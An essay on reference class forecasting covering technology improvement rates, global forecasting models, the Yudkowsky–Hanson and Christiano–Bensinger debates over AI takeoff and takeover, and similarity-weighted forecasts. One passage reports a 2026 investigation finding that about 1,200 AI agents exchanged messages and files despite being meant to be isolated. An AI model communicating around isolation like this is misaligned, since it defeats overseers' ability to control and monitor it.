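The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 229% for software that manages computer networks. The average is 19%, but more than 60% of the groups improve by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 improve faster than integrated circuits, which improve by 36.5% a year. A forecaster who uses computer chips as the precedent for a new technology is therefore comparing it with one of the fastest-improving technologies on record, and could easily miss this without a list of the slow ones. The number of patents in a group, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates.

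The individual estimates are less reliable than the overall pattern. The 20 fastest groups all involve software, yet Singh and colleagues say that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-term improvement in software. The formula therefore gives its most extreme estimates where there is least evidence to check them. Singh and colleagues take some reassurance from the similarity between the distribution of their estimates and that of Farmer and Lafond's measured rates. Two distributions can look alike even if many individual estimates are wrong, so a better test would measure the rate of improvement directly in some of the 1,757 groups.

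### One model for many series

Farmer and Lafond estimated a separate trend for each technology and pooled only the errors. A forecaster can go further and fit one model to all the series. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) call this a global method, and they call fitting a separate model to each series a local method. They compared the two on data that included cash withdrawals, hospital visits and the weather.

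A global method can work even when the series are not alike, contrary to what common sense suggests. On one dataset of 617 monthly series from a mixture of economic and demographic subjects, a single linear model with 25 parameters, which predicted each month from the previous 25, beat standard local methods. One of those local methods needed about 1,600 parameters to cover the whole set.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman explain this by the number of choices each method makes. Suppose a local method picks one of three formulas for each series. Across S series it has 3^S possible combinations, and with so many to choose from, some will fit the past by luck. A global method chooses once. They derive a limit on how much worse a method can do on new data than on past data:

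extra error < √[(log C + constant) / (2NS)]

C is the number of possible models or combinations of models, N is the number of effectively independent observations in each series, and the constant depends on how confident the forecaster wants to be. For the local method, log C is S × log 3, which grows in proportion to the S in the denominator, so adding series hardly helps. For the global method, log C stays fixed, so the limit shrinks as the dataset grows.

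In another experiment, they split a large dataset at random into ten groups and fitted one model to each. Accuracy improved, even though the series within a group had no more in common than before. This suggests that a global method can succeed without similar cases if the model is flexible enough. When they mixed 100,000 series, from hourly to yearly, simple global models did worse than local ones. A neural network beat the local methods once the researchers gave it details of each series, including how often it was recorded. Information about the type of case therefore still improved the forecasts.

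Several conditions limit how far this applies to long-range forecasting. The guarantee covers the average error across a set of independent series, and for a single series the local method has the better guarantee. The theory also covers only later values of series already in the set, so it offers no guarantee for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The forecasts were also short. One of the main monthly datasets called for forecasts 18 months ahead, while a government planning its energy supply has to look decades ahead.

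Baumgärtner and Farmer applied the same reasoning to renewable energy. Earlier studies had fitted separate models of solar and wind costs to each country, which meant estimating many parameters from few observations. Baumgärtner and Farmer instead fitted one model to all countries to forecast how far each country's costs would differ from the world average. These costs included installation, permits and everything else except the panel or turbine itself. The model was trained on five years of data at a time, and its two-year-ahead forecasts had a correlation with the actual differences of 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind.

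They also checked how much independent evidence their countries supplied. They had these costs for solar power in 42 countries, but costs had fallen everywhere together, so the 42 records contained only about as much information as five independent ones. Subtracting the worldwide trend raised the figure to about 15. Farmer and Lafond's earlier dataset may have a similar weakness, since 39 of its 53 technologies are in the chemical category and many of those records end in 1972, when the book that supplied them was published.

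### What the cost records leave out

Nagy and colleagues' ten-year requirement screens out early failures, as does the 50-country rule in the electrolysis study. Many technologies fail even earlier, and those that never reach the market have no price data. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* has a poor record of predicting breakthrough technologies.

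Farmer and Lafond removed a further 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs hadn't clearly fallen. This was reasonable for studying how improving technologies behave, but they used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have done. Their test of discarding half the technologies at random can't show how including failures would have changed the results, because the failures had already been removed.

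The effect could be large. Suppose the cost records imply that a young technology has a 5% chance of getting no cheaper, but one in five technologies at that stage disappears before it leaves a usable record. The chance of disappointment is then:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%

A forecaster can correct for this only with a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. Old patents or government research programmes could provide one, but someone would still have to find out what happened to each technology.

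The other main objection is that forecasters can learn little about new kinds of technology from steady declines in cost. Even an established trend can hide a change. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the remaining costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer think this is because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so they expect the price of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A forecaster who extended the overall trend would miss this leveling off. When Baumgärtner and Farmer withheld the most recent years, their forecasts agreed with the data within statistical error, but they concede that the global records are too short for a meaningful test of that part of the model.

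Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that, contrary to Moore's law, information technology's rate of improvement has increased over long periods. They conclude that a constant rate may be a fair approximation only over shorter periods. A wide dataset can account for such changes if it covers the right outcome. For instance, researchers have counted sudden jumps in technology, and David Roodman has fitted a single model to thousands of years of economic growth.

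Breaking a new technology into familiar parts can help too, as it did with wind farms. A fusion power plant would need buildings, pumps and turbines whose costs have long records. But nobody has sold electricity from fusion, so forecasters have no starting price for a trend and no cumulative production to put into Wright's law. Singh and colleagues' method could use fusion patents to estimate how quickly the technology is improving, but not when the first plant will work.

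## The case for starting from causes

In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who understand how something works can sometimes predict it before it has ever happened. His example is the first Moon landing. The engineers who planned it had no earlier landings to go by, but they used the known behaviour of fuel, metal and engines to work out which of many possible designs would reach the Moon.

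Most of the post is an imaginary dialogue. Plato argues that sleep and waking each arise from the other, so life must also arise from death, and souls must survive in the underworld. His opponent replies that a life may be more like a candle, which burns out for good. Both speakers reason from other cases, and nothing in the two comparisons shows which is better. They could make progress only by asking what goes on inside a living body.

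Yudkowsky accepts using base rates to predict how long a job will take when people have done that kind of job many times and usually underestimate the time it needs. But he argues that even then, forecasters need some understanding of causes. Someone who always finishes their Christmas shopping a day before Christmas wouldn't expect to finish a textbook a day before its deadline, because they know that different things delay the two jobs.

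His Plato makes two good replies. First, people trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have worked before, and that is a base rate too. Second, two people who agree on a causal explanation may both be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, calculated a maximum age for the Sun by assuming that its heat came from gravitational contraction. Geologists inferred from the rocks that the Earth was older than that. The geologists were right, and the physicists were wrong because their calculation left out nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet.

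Yudkowsky tries to allow for such mistakes by making only vague predictions about things he understands poorly. Some of his readers doubted that even these predictions would beat chance. One suggested collecting past questions and recording what each style of reasoning had predicted. That would be a fair test, but nobody in the discussion ran it.

### Hanson's hammer

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson were already arguing about this on a mailing list in 2005. Yudkowsky held that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. Hanson proposed a reference class made up of every event that someone had predicted and described as unlike anything before. A forecaster could count how many of those events happened and how long they took.

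Yudkowsky objected that anyone who proposed this class already had a good idea of what the count would show. He asked why they shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it.

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated what would happen once AI could improve itself, in a series of blog posts they later published as a book. Yudkowsky thought a single system could surpass everything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected growth to accelerate across the whole economy, with many AIs and their owners contributing to it.

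In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), a defence of his method, Hanson argues that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and that forecasters should ask which abstractions suit the question. An abstraction, in his sense, is a description that keeps some details and ignores the rest. For example, a person calculating how hard a hammer strikes needs to know its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil, while a person judging it as a wall decoration needs to know its texture and colour. A hammer and a mask with similar colours are therefore alike for a decorator but not for someone packing a toolkit.

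For machine intelligence, he chose abstractions from academic studies of innovation and economic growth. He argued that, in those terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar events, and that the arrival of AI could be another. He also derived a numerical growth forecast from them. His argument requires only that the same few quantities determine how fast each system grows, even if AI doesn't visibly resemble a farm.

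Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008). He argued that grouping humans, farming, industry and AI together nearly completes Hanson's argument, because the grouping already implies that the four will behave alike. He asked where the grouping came from.

Hanson had written that the volume and mass of a tool, such as a hammer, determine how inconvenient it is to carry. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is a nuisance to carry. People see this as soon as they imagine putting the pin in a toolkit. They correct the list of relevant features by thinking about what causes the inconvenience, without records of other awkward tools.

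Yudkowsky's other example was the hemlock that killed Socrates. One forecaster knows that other people who drank hemlock died, and predicts that Socrates will too. Another knows how the poison coniine interrupts signals between nerves and muscles, and could predict his death without having seen anyone drink hemlock. A reader complained that Yudkowsky had compared a child's reasoning with a graduate's. The second forecaster also relies on past cases, though they are cases of how molecules behave. A causal forecast still has to assume that the parts will behave as they did before, and it is safest when people have tested those parts thoroughly.

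Hanson gave a partly causal answer to the question about the boundary. In the comments, he described Yudkowsky's scenario as a stronger feedback loop suddenly increasing growth in a largely independent system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. He wrote that economists had studied such systems for decades and that thousands of researchers had checked the concepts. He and Yudkowsky therefore both thought that a reference class needed a reason behind it, but they disagreed about which reasons to trust.

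Hanson later turned this into a rule, which MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* summarises as a warning against inventing abstractions that apply only to distant things. Under it, a forecaster should first show that an idea works on familiar cases. Yudkowsky asked how anyone following this rule before humans existed could have anticipated human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The rule protects forecasters from untested theories, but it can leave them with nothing useful to say about a truly new process. Hanson still keeps to it, and in *Vet Abstractions* he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is their use of untested abstractions.

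### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for the dispute that follows when each side has its own reference class. He made this complaint in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where he compared three reference classes for self-improving AI.

| Reference class | Past cases | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a coming new world | Failed prophecies | Nothing much happens |
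| Jumps in the rate of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up |
| Changes in how complex designs arise | The origin of life, the start of human design | The future is very unlike the past |

A reader had suggested the class of prophecies, and Hanson the class of growth jumps. Yudkowsky offered the third to show how easily he could choose one too. He wrote that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled their cases and not the others.

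Yudkowsky contrasted this with a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked the students when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said one day before the deadline. Yudkowsky compares a forecast based on such past cases to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws. It works because the old cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, and because similar forces produce them all.

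Hanson's growth jumps could pass the first half of that test simply because they differ so much from one another. AI may differ from farming no more than farming differs from the evolution of animal brains. So the result depends on the second half, whether similar forces are at work, and a forecaster can't determine that by measuring how similar the cases look.

Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson had warned readers in advance to expect excuses for treating the next jump as an exception, which made any causal argument look like special pleading. Hanson replied that he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had, and that saying some kinds of argument tend to be weak doesn't halt a conversation. He suggested examining how well other people had done with the concepts Yudkowsky favoured, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky admitted that Hanson didn't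 usually try to end discussions. He proposed listing the underlying events without their labels, and thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI would then look weak.

Both suggestions are useful, but they don't settle the matter. An untested concept may still be correct, and removing the labels from a list of events can hide a real similarity as well as a false one. Hanson later gave another example when he treated advanced AI as one more generation of humanity's "descendants", whose values will differ from their ancestors'. A reply in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* points out that people could also call a nuclear weapon their child. Hanson's comparison still needs an argument that AI resembles descendants in the ways that matter.

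### The bomb of 1800

The dispute resumed in 2021 with mostly different participants. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the side that expects gradual change. In a written discussion that September, Christiano supported this view by arguing that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that larger rewards attract more people to do it. By the time an industry is as big as semiconductors or machine learning, people have probably already found the small ideas that would have a huge effect.

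Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that anyone could learn much about the power of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do virtually any cognitive task a human can) from such facts about industries. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day let humans build a bomb that could destroy a city. Bensinger argued that the history of how fast ships and buildings had grown was almost worthless as evidence of whether the bomb would also ignite the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. That depended on how the bomb worked, so even rough, uncertain reasoning about the physics would be more helpful.

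Bensinger made the same point with a bookshop. A customer looking for a particular book shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books, because this one does. He thought AGI was similar. Humans evolved without any knowledge of biochemistry or particle physics and later mastered both, and their general intelligence let them take over the world. He argued that once a forecaster knows a technology has that kind of intelligence, it no longer matters how rarely inventions like telescopes or steam engines gave anyone such power.

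Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the base rate. Suppose that new discoveries across many fields almost never have an immediate, enormous effect. Shah considered it reasonable to assume that this pattern has a cause nobody has identified yet, and to expect that cause to keep operating until there is evidence to the contrary. One could instead argue that the fields have nothing in common, so the pattern doesn't carry over.

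He supposed that 1 technology in 20 had produced an extreme effect of the relevant kind. A forecaster in 1800 who knew nothing else should then start with a probability of about 5% that the bomb would destroy the Earth. The 1-in-20 figure was hypothetical. A rough count of 50 technologies later suggested a 24% chance that a technology would make a big jump at some point in its history. Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" was a good reason to move away from 5%, and that reference classes were harder to use in that case.

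He illustrated this with a randomly generated claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. A forecaster who knows nothing about her can safely put the probability below 10%, because few people have one. The probability rises a little if Alice loves Halloween and a lot if she runs a haunted house every year. A visitor who sees the skeleton can be almost certain. The forecaster would learn more by studying Alice than by studying her neighbours, but the neighbours are a sensible place to start.

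Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much evidence the details must provide. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. If a technology has a detail that is k times as common among technologies with extreme effects as among others, the odds become k to 19.

| How many times as common the detail is | Probability of an extreme effect |
|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 34% |
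| 19 | 50% |
| 100 | 84% |

A bookshop sign is thousands of times as common on shops that sell books as on shops that don't, so the base rate for shops in general hardly matters. In Alice's case, a researcher could survey people who run haunted houses. For AGI, nobody can count how often general intelligence has preceded a sudden transformation, so the multiplier on the base rate has to come from an argument about causes, and the base rate determines how convincing that argument needs to be.

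### Whether AGI breaks the pattern

Shah accepted Bensinger's reasoning for technologies that depend on something like new physics, but he didn't think AGI was one of them. He thought the human brain might not differ in kind from an artificial neural network, and that AGI might be ordinary AI made larger. In that case, human-level ability would be no more of a turning point than the first bridge longer than ten metres. Bensinger replied that one could show this with facts about computer science and human thought, but not with a list of a hundred unimpressive inventions.

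Yudkowsky saw natural selection, humans and AGI as an obvious group, though he admitted they were too different and too few for a proper outside view. Christiano asked why the group didn't also include chimpanzees and present-day AI. He thought the differences between animals, and between current and future AI, were differences of degree that ordinary improvements would probably cover. If he is right, the record of ordinary AI progress is good evidence about AGI. That record could be misleading if some new ability changes what a system can do, as Yudkowsky believes happened with humans.

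Scientists had strong evidence of a break from precedent when they calculated that no ordinary fire could have burned for as long as the Sun. This gave them reason to expect an unknown source of energy before they knew what it was. Yudkowsky's side had no comparable calculation to show that larger versions of existing AI could never reach general intelligence.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worried that Bensinger's reasoning would apply too widely. A forecaster who gives a revolutionary jump more than a 5% chance because it depends on unknown physical facts would find it hard to justify lower odds for the many start-ups with plausible plans to transform an industry. The investor Peter Thiel had backed a number of ambitious companies working on physical technologies, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to its original vision.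 This was only an impression, but it suggests that a persuasive account of how something could happen should multiply its estimated odds by only a small factor.

Yudkowsky complained that gradual change sounds plausible in many areas where it turns out to be wrong, and that its defenders seem to decide afterwards which areas it covers. He compared this to a rule that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, when Heady occasions are identified partly by looking at the coin. As an example of gradual change failing, he said that Steve Jobs couldn't find a successor even 90% as good as himself. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, asked for a source, and Yudkowsky said an acquaintance had told him. Christiano replied that his claim was about technologies, not people. He asked what method let Yudkowsky expect the usual uneventful year for batteries, solar panels and robots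 without expecting the same for AI.

Ngo broadly agreed that claims about how AI thinks should outweigh historical examples. He listed three ways in which the examples could still help:

- **Similarities between fields.** Two technologies may follow the same underlying laws, such as those of statistics, even if nobody has noticed.
- **Human effort and insight.** If great leaps of insight are rare, a route to AGI that doesn't need one is more likely than a route that does.
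- **Errors in prediction.** If people usually exaggerate how different a new technology is from the old ones, they may be exaggerating about AGI.

Bensinger answered that you can't learn how powerful a bomb is from knowing that insight is rare, and that people in 1800 would have done better to study physics than to guess at their own biases. This argument is right about the size of the explosion but less convincing about how suddenly a technology arrives, who builds it and how many weaker versions come first, since those depend on researchers and investors as well as on physics.

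History can also help forecasters find the missing cause. Thomas Savery built a commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of how efficient such engines could be, and the early engines were very wasteful. The designers of the atomic bomb had the theory first and could calculate roughly what it would do. If sudden effects are more common when theory comes before construction, then AI, which researchers have developed largely by trial and error, looks more like the steam engine. Two examples can't establish that pattern, but a forecaster could test it on many more technologies.

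### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky made several smaller predictions while debating their main disagreement. About 15 years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared five of them with what had happened. The test for each was whose supporters would have been more surprised.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, lead towards machine intelligence? | Almost certainly not | It was promising | Yudkowsky |
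| Which would come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs became more alike | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one AI help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| What would matter more, better algorithms or more computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

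The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight overall advantage, but acknowledges that different weights could make the two about equal or put Hanson well ahead. It also endorses his policy of using abstractions that have predicted things before. Yudkowsky thinks that he himself did better than Hanson. One commenter on the retrospective suspected that Hanson would have rejected its interpretations of him.

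Both people scored in the table used both kinds of reasoning. Yudkowsky successfully reasoned from causes when he dismissed Cyc. He suggested replacing all its English words with random symbols and seeing what it could still do, and concluded that it understood almost nothing about the real world. Hanson's best prediction came from history. He noted that new technologies often begin with many designs, as with steam-powered cars, and then settle on one. AI researchers have since largely settled on neural networks, many of which use a single design, the transformer.

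Yudkowsky's argument against sharing was also causal. He reasoned that two AIs that had learned about apples separately would each store the idea in a form the other couldn't read. As evidence against him, the retrospective notes that engineers can combine two image generators by averaging their internal numbers. But those generators shared training, so this isn't quite the case he had in mind. Its better evidence is that engineers routinely reuse what one network has learned in systems built for other tasks. The questions about sharing knowledge and sharing improvements also overlap, so Hanson's three wins count as fewer than three independent successes.

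On computing power, Yudkowsky's mistake was plainer. He had estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. From 2012 to 2020, the amount of computing used to train AI systems doubled about every six months. The trend has not reversed. According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), those four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in one year. Nobody has found out how to build a human-level mind that runs on a desktop, though this evidence doesn't show that it's impossible.

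According to the retrospective, AIs were not exchanging knowledge themselves because they were not yet capable enough of acting on their own. This is now out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a July 2026 incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. This fits Hanson's expectation that sharing would be easy, but agents from one company passing messages is very different from rival systems trading what they have learned.

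The retrospective could not score the main prediction, that one AI would improve itself and leave the rest of the world behind, and the evidence from 2026 is still mixed. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, as rated by its own models. In a small independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering on research questions from two unpublished papers, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Rapid automation inside one company is closer to Yudkowsky's scenario than anything that existed in 2008. But it has taken months, human supervision and enormous amounts of hardware, which is also consistent with Hanson's view.

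## The case for weighting cases by similarity

Reference class tennis starts when each side treats its own cases as evidence and the other side's as irrelevant. A forecaster can avoid choosing between the two sets by keeping every case and giving the closer ones more weight. Experiments comparing a few close cases with many looser ones have had mixed results. Green and Armstrong got their best results from the single closest analogy. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012), Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found that a whole reference class did better in private-equity decisions than a few analogies the investor knew well.

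### Partial pooling

Suppose three close precedents for a new technology took 10 years on average to reach wide adoption, while the average for all technologies is 25 years. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method for data that come in groups, gives a forecast between the two.

The calculation needs two more numbers. One is σ, the spread of individual technologies within a class, here 9 years. The other is τ, the typical distance between a class's true average and the wide average, here 6 years. They show how far off each starting point is likely to be:

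- The average of the three close cases will typically differ from the true average of their class by 9/√3 = 5.2 years, simply by chance.
- The wide average will typically differ from it by 6 years, because classes really do differ.

Partial pooling weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error:

weight on the close cases = τ² / (τ² + σ²/3) = 36 / (36 + 27) = 0.57

forecast = 0.57 × 10 + 0.43 × 25 ≈ 16 years

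This treats the wide average as known exactly, which is reasonable if it comes from a large dataset. Technologies within a class also vary, so a forecast of 16 years for a single technology would typically be off by about 10 years.

Kahneman and Tversky's formula for book sales works the same way, except that its weight depends on how well publishers predict sales, while the weight here depends on τ, which measures how much classes differ. Changing τ changes the forecast a great deal.

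| τ | Weight on the three close cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 | 24 years |
| 3 years | 0.25 | 21 years |
| 6 years | 0.57 | 16 years |
| 12 years | 0.84 | 12 years |
| 20 years | 0.94 | 11 years |

Much of the dispute between the selective and broad approaches is about τ, the amount by which classes differ. The broad approach is nearly right when τ is small, because the three close cases then add little, but when τ is large the wide average is a poor guide and the selective approach is nearly right. The weight on the close cases also depends on how many there are. With τ at 6 years, a single close case gets a weight of 0.31, while twelve together get 0.84.

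The formula corrects only for chance. If a forecaster picked the three precedents because they spread quickly, their average is too low, and neither σ nor τ measures that bias.

### Giving each case its own weight

Partial pooling sorts cases into classes and counts every member of a class equally. The economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed an alternative in which each case has its own weight. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, in *Empirical Similarity* (2006), use this formula:

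forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Each y is the outcome of a past case, and each s is that case's similarity to the new one. The adoption lags that Fink and his co-authors estimated include 49 years for electricity, 6 for the Internet and 75 for rail freight. With similarity weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 on these three cases, the forecast is 37 years. If the forecaster swaps the weights on electricity and the Internet, the forecast falls to 24 years.

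Gilboa and colleagues calculate similarity from measurable characteristics of the cases:

s = e^(−d), where d = √[w₁(difference in characteristic 1)² + w₂(difference in characteristic 2)² + …]

Each w determines how much a characteristic matters. If every w is zero, the forecast is a plain average of all the cases, and if every w is very large, only near-identical cases count. No two cases are identical once the characteristics include the date and place, so a forecaster can't use only identical cases and ignore the rest.

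They propose estimating each w from the data. The forecaster predicts each past case from those before it and finds the values of w that make these predictions fit best. A statistical test then shows whether any w differs from zero. With data on enough technologies, a forecaster could use this method to check whether similar infrastructure needs make adoption lags more alike.

Similarity weighting also works for probabilities. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2010) defines a probability as a frequency in which more similar cases count for more. If 2 out of 10 past technologies made a sudden jump, the plain frequency is 20%. If those two resemble the new technology and count double, the weighted frequency is 4/12, or 33%. *A similarity-based approach to prediction* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2011) extends the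 method to whole distributions of outcomes.

Gilboa and colleagues designed the method mainly as a model of how people judge things like house prices. If buyers value a house by comparing it with similar houses, its price will be a kind of weighted average of earlier prices. The Internet's adoption lag did not come from people averaging the lags of electricity and the telephone. Forecasters can still use the method for technologies, but then its predictive accuracy is the only reason to trust it.

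A similarity-weighted average also can't continue a trend. If the last five outcomes were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, most people would predict 6, but no weighted average of those numbers can exceed 5. This is a serious problem for forecasting adoption lags, which have shrunk over time. For data recorded over time, Gilboa and colleagues suggest predicting the growth rate instead, and giving more weight to past periods that followed a similar pattern of growth. Even then, the predicted growth rate can't exceed the highest on record.

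### Averaging several reference classes

Forecasters often have too little data to estimate similarity, so they weight whole reference classes by judgment. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommended this in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) as a way out of "reference class tennis," in which each side insists on its own reference class. He proposed combining several classes according to their relevance and then adjusting the result with an inside view. Tom Davidson later used explicit weights of this kind to forecast when AGI will arrive.

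The course notes *combining forecasts* work through an example of forecasting whether the memoir *Will*, Amazon's best-selling non-fiction book the week before, would stay in the top three. The instructor had six weeks of data and four possible reference classes.

| Reference class | Stayed in the top three | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| In the top three last week | 5 of 15 | 51% |
| First last week | 1 of 5 | 26% |
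| In the top three last week and the top eight the week before | 1 of 4 | 18% |
| First last week and in the top eight the week before | 1 of 2 | 5% |

The instructor guessed how far each class's true frequency might be from the probability for *Will*, and added the error from having so few books. As in partial pooling, the instructor gave more weight to classes with smaller errors. The instructor also raised the top-three class's estimate by 10 percentage points, since a book in first place should do better than one in third. The combined forecast was 34%.

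The class most like *Will* got the least weight because it contained only two books. The four classes also overlapped, so some books counted several times. After allowing for this, the instructor settled on 36%. A colleague put the probability well above 50%, having noticed that autobiographies often stay near the top and that readers particularly liked this one. The colleague was right and had found useful evidence that none of the four classes captured, although one book can't show that the weights were wrong.

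Muehlhauser illustrates the final adjustment with a diner who has chosen a restaurant by combining several outside views, such as reviews and a friend's opinion. The diner then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, and so expects to enjoy the meal less. Adjusting a technology forecast can be much harder, even for experts who understand the causes. Processor speeds rose for decades and then stalled around 2004, which Muehlhauser counts as a success for the inside view. A researcher who had checked the semiconductor industry's planning reports commented on his post that the industry had warned of the main cause, leaking electric current, well in advance and with accurate dates. Yet the 2001 to 2005 editions still projected speeds that proved far too high. The industry called these figures targets, so they may not have been its real forecasts.

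David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record in prediction tournaments, also recommends consulting several reference classes. But he points out in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that each class depends on a model of the world. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might start from North Korean men's life expectancy of 68. Someone thinking about heredity might look at Kim's brother, father and grandfather, who died at 46, 70 and 82. A political scientist would look at other dictators.

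One reader asked how to set the weights and noted that even a short list of companies can be grouped in very many ways. Ten companies, for example, can form 1,023 different groups of one or more. The groups a forecaster thinks of are a small and probably biased sample, so the reader suggested making the forecast less certain.

Manheim doubted that weighting would solve the problem. He thought a good model could make the choice of class less important. If share prices move like a random walk, for example, past cases are useful mainly for estimating the size of the movements. He recalled that in one tournament he used the range of prices implied by the options market and easily beat forecasters who had built their own models from historical data. Farmer and Lafond similarly used data on other technologies to estimate the likely error of their solar forecast.

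Statisticians can also use the data to weight competing models, as economists have done with regression models of economic growth. A common method, Bayesian model averaging, assumes that exactly one of the models is correct. As data accumulate, it can put nearly all the weight on one model even when a mixture of models would predict better. According to another comment on Muehlhauser's post, a 2011 study got better results by comparing mixtures instead of single models.

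### Letting the data form the class

If similarity can be measured, researchers can let an algorithm pick the comparable cases and then test the resulting forecasts. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, did this with 21,808 US firms and records from 1950 to 2019. For each firm, an algorithm searched earlier years for firms with similar characteristics, such as profit margins, past growth and share price relative to earnings, and used their later sales growth as the forecast.

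Theising then checked whether the forecasts were calibrated. If they were, 10% of firms would grow more slowly than the forecast's 10th percentile, half would fall below its median, and so on. The table gives the average gap between the expected and actual shares of firms, in percentage points, across nine such percentiles for the best version of each method.

| Years ahead | Firms matched by the algorithm | All firms | Firms with similar sales | Firms in the same industry |
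|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 1.78 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 3.16 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

The algorithm did best at every forecast horizon. Analysts commonly compare firms within an industry, but for forecasts up to five years ahead, this did worse than making no selection. An obvious similarity can therefore be a poor basis for a reference class.

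More detail didn't always help either. When the algorithm used a long list of characteristics directly, its errors were 1.7 to 3.7 times as large as with the best single characteristic. The best results came from condensing the list into two or three summary measures, then including any firm that closely matched on at least one of them. This reduced the error by 38% to 71% compared with matching on one characteristic, the method in the earlier *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021).

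Theising tried 67,420 combinations of characteristics and settings for each distance, so the best scores were probably due partly to luck, and he didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. Calibration is also only part of what makes a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives every firm the same wide range can be well calibrated without saying much about any of them, so industry groups may be more informative than their scores suggest. The results support choosing cases by measured similarity, but they don't show that gradual weights work better than a cutoff, because the algorithm counted each selected firm equally and ignored the rest.

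Amazon is an exceptional case. Its sales grew by 2,891% in the year after 1995 and 823% the year after that, far beyond almost anything in its reference class. In most later years, its growth was close to the class's 75th percentile.

Transport planners often form reference classes from broad labels such as "light rail" and "metro". The post *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026) summarises a study of US mass transit projects. Its author ignored these labels and used a clustering algorithm to group projects with similar track length, number of stations, type of trains and share of the line underground, among other measurements. The author left out costs and delays so that the outcomes couldn't influence the groups.

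The new groups had different patterns of overruns, so planners using them would have added different amounts to their budgets. The post doesn't report the size of the change or which grouping would have better predicted the overruns of new projects. Without that comparison, a planner has no reason to prefer the clusters to the labels.

Dividing projects more finely leaves fewer in each group. Flyvbjerg's rail class had 46 projects. Splitting it evenly into four clusters would leave 11 or 12 in each, and the uplift for a 20% risk of overrun would depend on the two or three projects with the largest overruns. Researchers can also measure similarity from documents. *What drives risk similarity across construction projects?* (2026) uses a language model to compare more than 3,500 written descriptions of risks from 72 transport projects.

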